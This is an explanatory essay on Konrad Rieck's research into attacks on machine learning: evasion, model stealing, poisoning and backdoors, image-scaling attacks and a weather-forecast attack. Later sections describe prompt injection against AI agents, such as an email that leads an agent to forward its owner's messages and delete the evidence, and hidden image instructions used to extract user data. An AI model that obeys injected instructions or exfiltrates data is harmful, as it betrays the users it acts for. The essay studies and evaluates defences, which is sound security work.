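# Konrad Rieck on the robustness and security of learning systems

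## Who Konrad Rieck is and why he calls machine learning insecure

Konrad Rieck is a professor of computer science at the Technical University of Berlin. He works on computer security and on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer infers rules from examples. He heads the Chair of Machine Learning and Security at BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data, and is the institute's deputy director. On his home page, *Prof. Dr. Konrad Rieck*, he says that he builds systems that learn to protect computers and find security problems, and that he develops attacks on artificial intelligence and defences against them. He has given his views on the security of learning in a position paper he wrote alone in 2011, in keynotes, and in answers to journalists at a May 2026 press briefing, Science Media Center's *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz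 Cybersicherheit?* (2026). Most of the rest is in papers with several co-authors. The talk abstract *When Papers Choose their Reviewers* (Rieck, 2023) carries only his name, but the attack it describes came from a paper he wrote with five colleagues.

### The question of 2011

Rieck came to the subject by building defences. His doctoral thesis, dated 2009 in his group's list (Machine Learning and Security, *Publications*), was about detecting network intrusions with machine learning. Two years later, Rieck (2011) gave *Computer Security and Machine Learning* the subtitle "Worst Enemies or Best Friends?"

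The paper starts from the fact that in 2011 criminals had automated their attacks, while security specialists still did much of the work of discovering threats, analysing them and developing protection by hand. Rieck asked why defenders should not try automation too. Machine learning was the obvious candidate, but he saw few practical results and a good deal of scepticism among security people. He partly blamed researchers who had treated security "solely as a playground for benchmarking learning methods".

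He then named five things a learning system needs before anyone will use it for security. It must be effective and fast, and he thought most research had addressed only those two. Its operators must also be able to understand its decisions and correct them. Fifth, it must be robust, because any extension to a security system becomes a target itself. An adversary may tamper with the learning process or try to evade the finished detector.

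This last point did not worry him much at the time. He wrote that if designers considered attacks from the start, they could construct learning methods that withstand them, for example by randomising or diversifying the learning process. He answered the subtitle by saying that the fields were far from enemies and that he had "good hope" of making them friends in the near future, though he granted that the paper could not rule out the difficulties in general. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson had suggested in 2010 that learning should only preprocess data. Rieck was bolder and wanted it in the first line of defence, where attackers can most easily reach it, because only there could it stop threats that nobody had seen before.

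### Average error and the worst case

Seven years later Rieck, by then at TU Braunschweig, sounded quite different. He gave the keynote at the tenth German OWASP Day, a conference on application security (OWASP is a non-profit organisation for software security). It took place in Münster on 20 November 2018, according to the announcement by SCHUTZWERK (2018), one of the sponsors. His slides, *Sicherheitslücken in der künstlichen Intelligenz* ("Security holes in artificial intelligence"; Rieck, 2018), lead up to the line "Machine learning is insecure!" The copy on a slide-sharing site consists of notes, pictures and formulas, so readers have to supply some of the connecting steps.

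Rieck argues that machine learning originally had no notion of security, because its inventors designed the algorithms for "peaceful environments", and that these algorithms minimise average-case error, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. How far this argument holds depends on how training works.

The keynote uses handwriting recognition as its example. A learning algorithm receives data X (images of letters) with labels Y (which letter each image shows) and infers from them a learning model Θ. The model is a set of numerical parameters that define a prediction function $f_\Theta: X \to Y$. Given a new image x, the system outputs $f_\Theta(x)$. In the simplest case there are two labels, −1 and +1. Each input is a point in a space with one dimension per measurement, and the function divides that space into a −1 region and a +1 region. The border can be a straight line or, for a neural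 network, far more irregular. Rieck stresses that the model has to generalise to inputs that were not in the training data, so memorising the training data is no use.

The slides do not spell out how the algorithm picks Θ. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, give the usual formula:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \ell(x, y, \theta)$$

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how far the prediction for x is from the true label y. The best parameters minimize the total loss over the training set D, and therefore also the average loss.

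Suppose a spam filter trained in this way errs on one message in a hundred. That may be tolerable for ordinary mail, but a spammer who finds one spam message that the filter lets through can send it a million times, and the filter will be wrong every time. The sum above doesn't account for this, since it counts each training message once and relies on future mail resembling past mail. A seminar description from Rieck's institute at TU Braunschweig, from the winter of the keynote, gives an example in which the spammer swaps words for synonyms until the classifier lets the message through.

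How an attacker can exploit such a gap depends on the threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the keynote, Rieck identifies three points of attack, two on a finished model and one on its training.

### Evasion: the smallest change that works

Evasion is an attack on a finished model through its inputs. The attacker usually relies on an adversarial example, an input changed slightly and on purpose so that the model predicts wrongly. Rieck writes the search for one as

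$$\arg\min_t \; d(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_\Theta(x + t) = y^*$$

where x is the original input, t is the change, d(t) is the size of the change and y\* is the label that the attacker wants. In words: of all the changes that turn the prediction into y\*, find the smallest. Warnecke and Rieck use a looser condition, under which any label other than the original one counts as success. With only two labels the conditions are the same.

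A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. For example, with weights w = (3, 4), constant b = −5 and input x = (3, 1), the score is 3·3 + 4·1 − 5 = 8, so the prediction is +1. The boundary between the two predictions is the line where the score is zero.

The attacker reaches the boundary with the smallest change by moving x in the direction opposite to the weights w. Each unit of movement in that direction lowers the score by the length of w, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The score starts at 8, so the distance to the boundary is 8/5 = 1.6. The change is −(8/25)·(3, 4) = (−0.96, −1.28), which takes x to (2.04, −0.28), where the score is 6.12 − 1.12 − 5 = 0. Moving slightly further in the same direction changes the prediction to −1.

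The distance to the boundary measures how fragile the prediction is, because it is the size of the smallest disturbance that can change the label. A shift shorter than 1.6 in any direction leaves the label unchanged. The score of 8 doesn't measure fragility by itself, since multiplying w and b by ten raises it to 80 without moving the boundary. A prediction can therefore look very confident and still be close to the boundary. Whether 1.6 is close depends on the scale of the data, since it is a tiny shift for inputs that range from 0 to 100 but a large one for inputs that range from 0 to 5.

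In the same example, shifting x by 1.7 in a random direction flips the label about 11% of the time, while an attacker who knows the weights can always flip it with a shift of the same length. With a thousand input values instead of two, a random shift of that length would almost never flip the label, but the attacker's still would every time. Testing a model with random noise therefore shows how it behaves on average but reveals very little about how well it resists attack, which is the worst case.

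The best attack also depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change. In the keynote Rieck shows a "sparse" and a "dense" attack on a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. A simple greedy search finds both by altering pixels until the image reaches the boundary. In the linear example, a sparse attack would lower only the second value, which has the larger weight, by 2. A dense attack that keeps the largest change as small as possible would lower both values by 8/7, or about 1.14. Dense attacks are most effective on inputs with many values. With 1,000 weights of average size 0.1, changing each value by 0.05 can move the score by 5, and an image easily has more than 1,000 pixels.

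A support vector machine places its boundary with a margin around the training examples, but Rieck's toy attack still succeeds against it. Averaging over the training data therefore cannot be the only problem. A model's boundary can lie well away from the training examples and still be close to a new input.

Nobody can read the shortest path off a neural network's weights, but an attacker can follow the slope of the loss. Warnecke and Rieck describe the standard method, which computes how the loss changes with each input value and nudges every value in the direction that raises it. The parameters, which training adjusts to lower the loss, stay fixed during the attack. The attacker has to know these parameters, which researchers call white-box access. Warnecke and Rieck write that an attack with such access almost always succeeds, but they also call it a strong assumption for real-world attacks.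 In the black-box case, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, and has to estimate the slope. The simplest estimate takes two queries per input value, or about 300,000 queries for a single step on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Better estimates need fewer, but a service may still refuse that many.

A small change can still be visible. Warnecke and Rieck define the change as imperceptible, but in the keynote Rieck gives an object-recognition example, in which a network mistakes an aeroplane for a car, and notes that the perturbations are visible but irrelevant to a human observer. In his most realistic case, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues (2016) confined the whole change to the surface of a pair of glasses, and a face-recognition system then identified the wearer as the actress Milla Jovovich. Anyone can see the glasses, but they give a person no reason to think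 of Jovovich.

### Model stealing: reading the parameters through the outputs

In the second attack the adversary wants the model itself, or what it contains. Rieck's formula is

$$\arg\min_Z \; |Z| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Theta \approx r(Z, f_\Theta)$$

Z is the set of inputs that the attacker submits, |Z| is the number of those inputs, and r is a procedure that reconstructs the parameters from the answers. The attacker wants a good copy with as few queries as possible.

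Rieck's toy example is again a linear classifier, which he probes with orthogonal inputs, meaning inputs that vary one direction at a time. On the classifier from above, three queries are enough if the service returns scores. The input (0, 0) gives −5, which is b. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give −2 and −1, and subtracting b leaves the weights 3 and 4. If the service returns only labels, the attacker has to find the boundary by trial and error, which takes more queries. Either way, the attacker can then use the stolen copy to prepare an evasion, working out the change (−0.96, −1.28) without another query.

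Rieck groups related attacks with this one, including membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, and model inversion, which reconstructs data from the model. His realistic example is an inversion attack on face recognition by Matt Fredrikson and colleagues (2015). 80% of the extracted faces were recognised, a result he called "not perfect but still scary". He classes all of these as attacks on the model's confidentiality, which is a little imprecise, since the face recognition attack reveals a training image and harms the person in it.

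### Poisoning and backdoors: attacking before the model exists

Poisoning happens earlier. The attacker manipulates the training data, or the model before anyone uses it:

$$\arg\min_Z \; |Z| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Theta^* = g(X \cup Z, Y)$$

Now Z is a set of poisoned examples, g is the learning algorithm and Θ\* is the model that the attacker would like the victim to have. The task is to bring that model about with as few added examples as possible. (The slide leaves the labels of the added examples implicit.)

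Often the attacker wants to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose the linear classifier has a third input that is 1 if a small mark is in the corner of the picture and 0 otherwise. If no picture in the honest training data has the mark, those data don't constrain the third weight. If the attacker then adds some examples with the mark and the label −1, training might settle on a weight of −20. The old input still scores 8 without the mark, but adding the mark lowers the score to −12 and flips the prediction. Anyone who tests the model on ordinary pictures will measure the same accuracy as before, because those pictures lack the mark.

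Rieck gives two examples from road traffic. In a driving simulation, Yingqi Liu and colleagues (2018) planted a backdoor that made the system steer hard to the right when an artificial traffic sign appeared. Tianyu Gu and colleagues (2017) retrained a traffic-sign classifier on poisoned data, after which it misread a stop sign that carried a very small trigger. Rieck acknowledges that both attacks require access to the training data or the model. He says attackers can get this access through the supply chain of learning technology. A company that trains on data from strangers or downloads a finished model can give outsiders such access.

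### What "insecure" covers

Security specialists distinguish integrity, which an attacker violates by tampering, from confidentiality, which an attacker violates by learning a secret. Rieck says that adversarial examples violate the integrity of the prediction, poisoning and backdoors violate the integrity of the model, and model stealing and related attacks violate confidentiality. When he called machine learning insecure, he meant that it guarantees neither integrity nor confidentiality. He added that learned models are not the same as human perception and understanding.

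Rieck's scheme leaves out availability, the third property that security specialists usually list. Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari, who wrote a survey with Fabio Roli that Rieck recommended to his audience, includes it in his own table. Under availability, he lists "sponge" attacks, which use up a system's time or energy, and indiscriminate poisoning, which ruins a model for everyone.

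Rieck's 2018 verdict is also blunter than some of his joint work from the same period. A year earlier, he was one of nine authors of a paper on Android malware detection titled *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* Machine learning can be "more secure" and still be insecure, but the optimism of 2011 had gone. In the keynote, he told his audience that no known defence was strong, including randomisation.

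## Why he says current defences do not hold

In the second half of the 2018 keynote, Rieck turned to defences, starting with three reasons why defence is hard: the adversary controls the input, training data are difficult to verify and clean, and attackers often have direct access to the prediction function, so they can test their attacks in advance.

He then distinguished integrated defences, which are learning algorithms that resist attack by themselves, from operational defences, which apply an ordinary algorithm with security in mind. Under both he wrote "No strong defenses currently known!" He discussed four examples without saying which strategy each belonged to. Randomisation and added complexity change the prediction function, so they fit the integrated strategy, while monitoring and testing fit the operational one.

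### The four defences of the keynote

One defence tries to stop attackers from following the slope of the loss, either by making the prediction function very complicated (Rieck mentions fractals) or by hiding its gradients, the slopes in each input direction. Rieck objects that the attacker can approximate the true function. Suppose the linear classifier from above (weights 3 and 4, score 8) returns only a label. Its output is then flat almost everywhere, so the attacker can't use its slope. But the boundary is still in the same place, and the attacker can fit a smooth copy to the labels, as in model stealing, and follow the slope of the copy.

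Randomisation adds noise to the output or picks features at random for each prediction. Rieck considered this ineffective for the same reason. Suppose the noise on the score of 8 has a standard deviation of 10. One answer is nearly useless to the attacker, but the average of 400 answers is typically off by only 0.5. The noise also gives honest users the wrong label about a fifth of the time. Random feature selection averages out too. If the classifier drops each input value half the time, its average weights are 1.5 and 2, which point in the same direction as the original 3 and 4.

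For both objections Rieck cited Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They found that seven of nine new defences relied on obscured gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. However, they could not refute the claims made for adversarial training, in which the model learns to classify adversarial examples generated during training correctly. Rieck's slides leave this defence out, although it is an integrated defence in his sense and the main source of progress since.

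Progress on defences has been slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures showing ten kinds of object. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Without attacks, the task has been easy for years, and the best models get nearly every picture right. The score is far from a guarantee, because an attacker who can choose the picture will choose from the 26% that the model gets wrong under attack.

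In monitoring, the operator leaves the model unchanged but links each query to an account and looks for unusual behaviour, such as a long series of nearly identical inputs. Rieck saw limited use for this in practice. It works only if the model runs on the operator's server, because the operator cannot see what an attacker does with a downloaded copy. The operator must also identify users reliably, since an attacker can otherwise spread the queries over many accounts.

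The last defence is better testing. Developers can test inputs near the boundary, try rare cases, or measure how much of a neural network their tests activate. They can also train several models and look at the inputs on which the models disagree. Rieck pointed to the "inherent limitations" of testing, and there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if each can go up one step, down one step or stay the same, the image has 3 to the power of 150,528 variants. Comparing models doesn't help where they all make the same mistake, and adversarial examples made for one model often work on another.

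Even so, he ended the keynote by calling the testing and verification of learning a promising direction. Verification avoids the counting problem because it proves that no change below a certain size can alter a prediction. For the linear classifier, that size is the distance of 1.6, but it is far harder to calculate for a large neural network.

### Android malware: more changes for the attacker

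One of Rieck's joint papers, *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017), did measurably harden Drebin, an Android malware detector that Rieck had helped to build. Drebin checks an app's files, without running them, for features such as a request for permission to send text messages. A linear classifier then scores the app. Ordinary training puts a lot of weight on a few features, so an attacker only needs to change those few.

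The remedy is to cap the weights during training. If an attacker changes K features, turning x into x′, the score can fall by no more than K times the largest weight:

$$f(x) - f(x') \le K \cdot \max_j |w_j|$$

In the experiments, the largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the standard detector and 0.5 in the hardened one. An app with a score of 5 would therefore need at least two changes to evade the standard detector and at least ten to evade the hardened one. The hardened detector has to spread its decision over many features, which makes the model less compact and lowers its detection rate slightly when nobody attacks.

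Demontis and colleagues worked with 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps and set each detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of the benign ones. They used an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence, and their attacker knew the trained model completely, including the capped weights. Standard Drebin's detection rate fell to 60% after two features were changed, while the hardened version took fifteen changes to fall that far. They call this an improvement of about ten times, though fifteen divided by two is 7.5.

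The defence makes evasion harder, but an attacker who can make fifteen changes still gets 40% of the malware through. The paper calls the approach "clearly not bulletproof". Encryption can hide the malicious code from Drebin altogether, and if malware has the same features as a harmless app, no learning algorithm can tell them apart. The main hope was that attackers would find it difficult to make many changes without breaking the app.

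In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 to show that an attacker can evade both Drebin and its hardened version with realistic malicious apps. Their software inserts code from other programs and needs only minutes per app on average. They also argue that a limit on the number of changed features matters less for real programs than earlier work had assumed. Inserted code can add many features at once, so changing fifteen features need not take fifteen separate edits.

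### Image scaling: a cause that fits in one formula

The best counterexample to Rieck's verdict concerns image scaling, a step that comes before the learning model. Many image models accept only one size of picture, so software first shrinks anything larger. Xiao and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can prepare a picture whose content changes when the software shrinks it, so that a person sees a cat but the model receives a dog. The attack works on any model because the attacker only needs to know the scaling algorithm and the target size.

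Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, a paper that Rieck co-authored, found the cause. Many scaling algorithms use only a small share of the original pixels. Let β be the ratio of the old width to the new one, and σ the width of the window of pixels that the algorithm combines into each new pixel. For square pictures, the share r of pixels that the algorithm uses is at most

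$$r \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}$$

Shrinking a picture from 1,120 by 1,120 pixels to 224 by 224 gives β = 5. The simplest algorithm copies single pixels, so σ = 1 and at most 1/25, or 4%, of the pixels affect the smaller picture. An attacker who overwrites these pixels controls the model's input, while a person looking at the full picture mostly sees the other 96%.

There are two ways to fix this. One is to use a scaling algorithm that averages all the pixels, so the kernel width σ grows with the scaling ratio β and the attacker has no small set of pixels to target. The other is to keep the old algorithm but first replace each pixel it will use with the median of the surrounding pixels it won't use. To control that median, an attacker has to change about half of those surrounding pixels.

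The team again tested against an attacker who knew the defence. With averaging, the attacker could still make the model receive the wrong picture every time, but only by overwriting so much of the original that the hidden picture was visible in every case. The median filter withstood attack until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each window, and changing 20% already left clear traces. Participants in a user study noticed the manipulation in the vast majority of cases. When attackers did not know about the filter, it stopped every attack and restored the original prediction for at least 99.6% of the manipulated images.

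The authors call this a "rare success of defenses" and attribute it to image scaling having a well-defined structure, in contrast to the complexity of deep learning. BIFOLD's *Preventing image scaling attacks on machine learning* quotes Rieck as saying that the analysis allowed the team to identify a few algorithms that withstand the attack. This fits his 2018 verdict fairly well, because the defence secures the scaling step but leaves the learning model unchanged, so an attacker can still use adversarial examples against the model.

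The fix also protects only the systems that use it. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), Erwin Quiring, Andreas Müller and Rieck added methods for detecting manipulated images, so that operators can scan whole collections. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, described images with hidden instructions that appeared only when an AI system scaled them down. The firm used them to extract user data from several products, including Google's command-line assistant, Gemini CLI.

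### The 2020 competition: many layers, few learning attacks

Rieck had suggested two remedies in 2011, randomisation and diversification. He gave up on randomisation in the keynote, but his group won a competition with diversification two years later. Microsoft had asked for detectors of Windows malware that caught at least 90% of malicious files, raised false alarms on at most 1% of harmless ones and answered within five seconds. Attackers, who saw only each detector's yes-or-no verdict, then tried to get 50 malware samples past it while keeping the malware working.

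Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020), in *Against All Odds*, describe the winning entry, PEberus. It combines several kinds of defence, and an alarm from any of them is enough to reject a file:

- Simple checks look for suspicious content in parts of the file that the program never uses, a popular place for harmless-looking padding.
- Six classifiers judge the file, each in its own way. In one of them, extra features can only raise the malware score, so padding cannot make a file look more innocent. Another uses hand-written signatures of known malware.
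- A memory of files already classed as malware catches new files that closely resemble them.

PEberus's memory is a version of the monitoring that Rieck had judged inadequate in 2018. It avoids one of his objections because it records files rather than users, so an attacker gains nothing by opening more accounts. It still works only if the attacker has to send queries to a server, as the competition required.

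Of the attack files that the organisers confirmed as working, 23% evaded PEberus, compared with 58% for the second-placed defence and 94% for a baseline. But one of the five attackers got all 50 samples through. This team encrypted the malicious part of each program, which PEberus could not inspect because it never runs the files. The team needed only 741 queries after practising on its own models. Another attacker succeeded with 18% of the files, and one that used a search algorithm to pad malware with harmless content got nothing past PEberus.

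It is doubtful how much this shows about learning, since most attackers, according to the paper, seem to have built their samples without considering learning at all. The paper predicted more systematic attacks as detectors improved. The 23% therefore measures resistance to five particular attackers in 2020, who had limited access, and could be quite different against someone who had studied the design. Of the three co-authored defences, only the one for image scaling withstood a fully informed attacker without serious losses, and its designers knew exactly what they had to repair.

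### Agents that cannot tell data from instructions

However, knowing the cause of a weakness is not always enough to fix it. In his column *Agentic AI* (March 2026), Rieck discusses AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act for a user, for instance by answering email. He argues that computer scientists have tried for decades to keep data and instructions apart, and that agents "simply throw this principle out the window". An agent can never distinguish the two with certainty. His example is the sentence "Wait, stop, I'm speaking now!", which could be a quotation or a command.

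Attackers exploit this with prompt injection. They hide instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an email, document or website, and the agent follows them. Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers learned to send the command and the data through separate channels, but a language model takes in both as one stream of text. Training can teach the model to prefer the user's instructions, but attackers can look for exceptions to this learned tendency. Rieck writes that "we have not found any reliable mechanisms" to prevent the problem.

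Rieck compares giving an agent access to your email to giving a stranger your house key and hoping they will only water the flowers. The agent can read private messages, write in your name and make decisions, and nothing guarantees that it will stick to its task. The comparison describes the access well but is slightly off on motive, because the agent need not have bad intentions. It is more like a helpful stranger who also obeys any note that comes through the letterbox. Rieck makes a similar point when he warns that prompt injection can turn an assistant into an accomplice.

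Rieck wants people to use agents once they have mastered the technology, not because they fear missing out. He asks which uses justify a security risk, where people can deploy agents so that mistakes remain correctable, and what damage they are prepared to accept, and he admits that none of these questions is easy. They are questions for an operational defence in the keynote's sense. Mistakes are much easier to correct when an agent drafts replies for a person to approve than when it sends them itself, because nobody can recall a leaked document.

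### Rare in practice, but not solved

Jonas Geiping, who leads a research group at the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, was less alarmed. At the May 2026 Science Media Center briefing, he described the classic scenario of an email that gets an agent to forward its owner's messages and delete the evidence. He said researchers had not seen much of this in practice, because it is not easy to make an attack on a machine learning model reliable enough to profit from. He added that attackers would have more reason to try once companies let models make decisions on their own, for example in customer service. He left open whether the models would become safer.

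Geiping and Rieck can both be right, because Geiping's point is about how often attacks happen and Rieck's is about whether anything guarantees that they fail. Demonstrations by security firms don't settle the matter either, because their auditors don't need to make money from an attack. For example, Trail of Bits showed that Perplexity's Comet browser was vulnerable by finding four prompt injection techniques that could have exposed private Gmail data through its AI assistant.

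Research on defences mostly supports Rieck. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Most of these defences were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Defences that relied on hidden gradients had failed in much the same way in 2018.

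Developers' own figures show why a low success rate can mislead. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic reported that a single prompt injection attempt succeeded about 5% of the time on one benchmark, but an attacker with ten attempts succeeded at least once about a third of the time. Anthropic has since released newer models, so these numbers are dated. The gap between one attempt and ten matters more, because an attacker can easily send ten emails.

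The most direct answer to Rieck's complaint is to restore the separation outside the model. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues did this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) with a system called CaMeL. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model processes the untrusted content but cannot use tools. Ordinary software executes the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that break the security rules. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in a test suite for agents, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

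This is stronger protection than training a model to ignore suspicious text, because it doesn't rely on the model recognising an attack. But somebody has to write the security rules, and the approach suits tasks that the first model can plan before anyone has read the content. Although it protects the system's actions, a manipulated email can still make the second model produce a false summary, which the user may then act on.

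## What a realistic attacker can reach

How much these weaknesses matter depends on who is attacking and what they can reach. Rieck wants threat models to include attacks on the learning itself, a point he made in 2011. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), which he wrote with seven colleagues, lists an inappropriate threat model among the field's common mistakes. Someone who builds a malware detector, for example, should consider how malware authors will try to evade it or poison its training data. But Rieck also wants threat models to assume only changes that attackers can really make.

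That limit is the subject of ALISON, a project that the German Research Foundation is funding from 2023 to 2026. According to TU Berlin, it investigates attacks and defences in the problem space of learning algorithms rather than the feature space. The problem space contains the real objects, such as programs or documents, and the feature space contains the numbers that software computes from them. Drebin, the Android malware detector, turns an app into a long list of ones and zeros, with a one for each feature the app has. An attacker can change a one to a zero directly in the feature space, but making the same change in the problem space may require removing the permission to send text messages from malware that makes money by sending them.

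In symbols, software maps an object z to its features φ(z). The attacker needs a new object z′ that still does its job and satisfies

$$f_\Theta(\varphi(z')) = y^*$$

An attacker who finds feature values that fool the model still needs a working program with those features, and there may not be one. Even if one exists, the attacker usually can't calculate it from the feature values. Pierazzi and colleagues, who evaded Drebin with realistic apps, also require the new object to look plausible and to survive any cleaning the defender does first. Digital images are much easier to attack because the attacker can set each pixel directly.

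### What attackers do in practice

In July 2022 Rieck, Battista Biggio, Nicholas Carlini and Pavel Laskov ran a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Among other questions, they asked the 24 participants which attacks are most likely to appear in practice. The seminar report, *Security of Machine Learning* by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, contains answers from two working groups, neither of which included Rieck.

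Giovanni Apruzzese and three others looked at the real-world impact of the research. They found that computer vision was "inflated" with papers on very effective attacks, while researchers neglected areas such as finance that may attract attackers more. Practitioners seemed not to care about the security of their models, which the group blamed on papers that make simplistic assumptions and test on old benchmarks. The group also recognized why researchers work this way. Most deployed systems are closed, and testing them without permission can cause legal trouble. Once a company fixes a flaw, nobody can repeat the experiment, so the paper gets few citations.

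Laskov, Carlini and three others argued that in many practical cases, whether an attacker who can only send queries can succeed within a budget matters more than whether one with unlimited time and full knowledge can succeed. They thought the average or median number of queries would be a useful measure of the effort in most cases. That effort also depends on the attacker's goal. Somebody who wants to get one particular film past a copyright filter has to put in whatever effort that film requires, but somebody who wants to post any nude picture can choose the one that takes the least effort to get through.

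Randomisation looks more useful from this perspective than it did to Rieck in 2018. In the earlier example with the noisy classifier, an attacker needed 400 answers to cancel most of the noise. That makes little difference to an attacker with unlimited queries, but it makes an attack hundreds of times more expensive for one who pays for each query. The group suspected that some noise might make existing query attacks nearly impossible, and agreed that somebody should investigate.

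At the same seminar, Kathrin Grosse presented interviews with 15 practitioners and a survey of 139. She reported that evasion and poisoning occur in practice, though neither seemed frequent yet.

The page for the Dagstuhl seminar *Security of Machine Learning* lists *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), by Apruzzese and colleagues, among the seminar's results. Five of the six authors attended. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that actual attackers get past learning systems with simple tactics and that researchers should include the attacker's costs in their threat models. They could not identify anyone who had computed gradients for a real attack, according to the summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this to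 intrusion detection, the subject of Rieck's thesis. There, an attacker can't see the model's gradients, and the system isn't built to answer an outsider's queries.

This evidence is incomplete, because an evasion that works perfectly raises no alarm and researchers may never see it. I still expect attackers to prefer simple methods as long as those work, and prompt injection fits the argument well because it needs only a well-chosen sentence. Rieck's recent attacks on weather forecasts and backends all use gradients, so they need a different kind of attacker. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) objects that it is unclear who would want to carry out some supposedly real-world attacks, and the same objection is worth raising about his.

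### False weather from one satellite

A realistic attacker on weather forecasts would probably be a government. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked Google's GenCast, then the leading machine-learning model for forecasting. Conventional systems simulate the physics of the atmosphere, while GenCast learned from past weather. It takes the last two states of the atmosphere and refines random noise in 40 steps into a forecast for the next 12 hours. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as input.

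Each state is a grid of 65,160 points with more than five million values. Weather services calculate these values by data assimilation, which combines readings from satellites, ground stations, balloons, ships and aircraft with the previous short-term forecast. Satellites supply about 90% of the data.

The imagined attacker controls the data from one polar-orbiting satellite, out of roughly 100 weather satellites, and knows GenCast's parameters, which are public. Such a satellite passes over every point about twice a day, so it can influence the whole grid, but only slightly. The authors therefore allow only noise that averages zero. They limit the increase to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the usual gap between the short-term forecast and the assimilated state. The attacker solves

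$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathcal{A}\big(f(X^t + \delta^t,\; X^{t-1} + \delta^{t-1})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu_v = 0, \; \sigma_v \le \epsilon$$

Here f is the forecasting procedure, X is the last two states and δ is the changes to them. For each variable v, such as temperature, the changes have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and ε is the limit on their size. The function A gets smaller as the forecast approaches what the attacker wants, for example strong wind over London. Unlike Rieck's evasion formula from 2018, this one fixes a limit on the size of the changes and minimizes A within it. Following the slope through all 40 steps would take too much computing, so the attack approximates them with two steps, one at a high noise level and one at a low noise level.

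They tested the attack on 100 places chosen at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, changing the data two days before the target time. On average, noise of about 0.08% was enough to produce a forecast of extreme wind or temperature, and less than 0.05% was enough for extreme rain. At the full 0.25%, the attack added 111 km/h to the forecast wind speed, 24.6 °C to the temperature or 221 mm to the rainfall over 12 hours. It could also hide real disasters. In one test, it diverted the forecast path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. It also hid the European heat wave of 2006, but the false forecast gave 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which any forecaster would question. The researchers note that an attacker could aim for a more believable temperature.

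The experiments limit the size of the noise but not the number of values changed, and the attacker may change values across the whole grid. The abstract's claim that the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements is therefore misleading.

Extra noise increases the variance of the data, so in principle a statistical test can reveal it. But even a defender with perfect knowledge of the normal variance, which no real weather service has, detected only about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rain with this test.

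The researchers found no good technical defence. A service could check every extreme forecast against a conventional one, but an attack that hid a storm would never trigger the check. A disagreement would also be weak evidence of an attack, because models like GenCast can predict extreme weather earlier than conventional systems. Adversarial training would probably require too much computation. The researchers recommend using only trusted data where safety is at stake, and delaying large-scale deployment unless services can fully trust their data sources.

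The study does not fully meet ALISON's standard, because its attack changes the grid, which is the feature space, while a satellite operator controls only the readings that go into data assimilation. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their noise limit is conservative and that future models will probably work directly from the observations. The noise limit addresses only the size of the change. The study does not show that one satellite can produce the right pattern of changes after assimilation has mixed its readings with those from other sources. The attacker also calculates that pattern from the complete grid, so would have to know or predict the other sources' readings.

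A government that runs its own satellite already has access, at little extra cost. Anyone else would have to break into a satellite, its ground station or its transmissions, and the authors think the attack may be beyond typical cybercriminals. The attacker would also have to sustain the attack, since services update their forecasts continually. Forging a storm warning would surely be an easier way to cause a panic. Hiding a storm from another country without leaving evidence is harder by other means, so I find that threat more convincing. It would work only if forecasters trusted the learned model over conventional ones, which would probably still show the storm.

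### One picture, two answers

In a talk at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) on 18 December 2025, Rieck presented two attacks on machine learning backends, both from joint papers. A backend is the hardware and software that do the calculations beneath every learning system, including mathematical libraries and accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs). According to the abstract, *Attacks on Machine Learning Backends* (Rieck, 2025), people typically discuss the security of machine learning in terms of adversarial robustness and data privacy.

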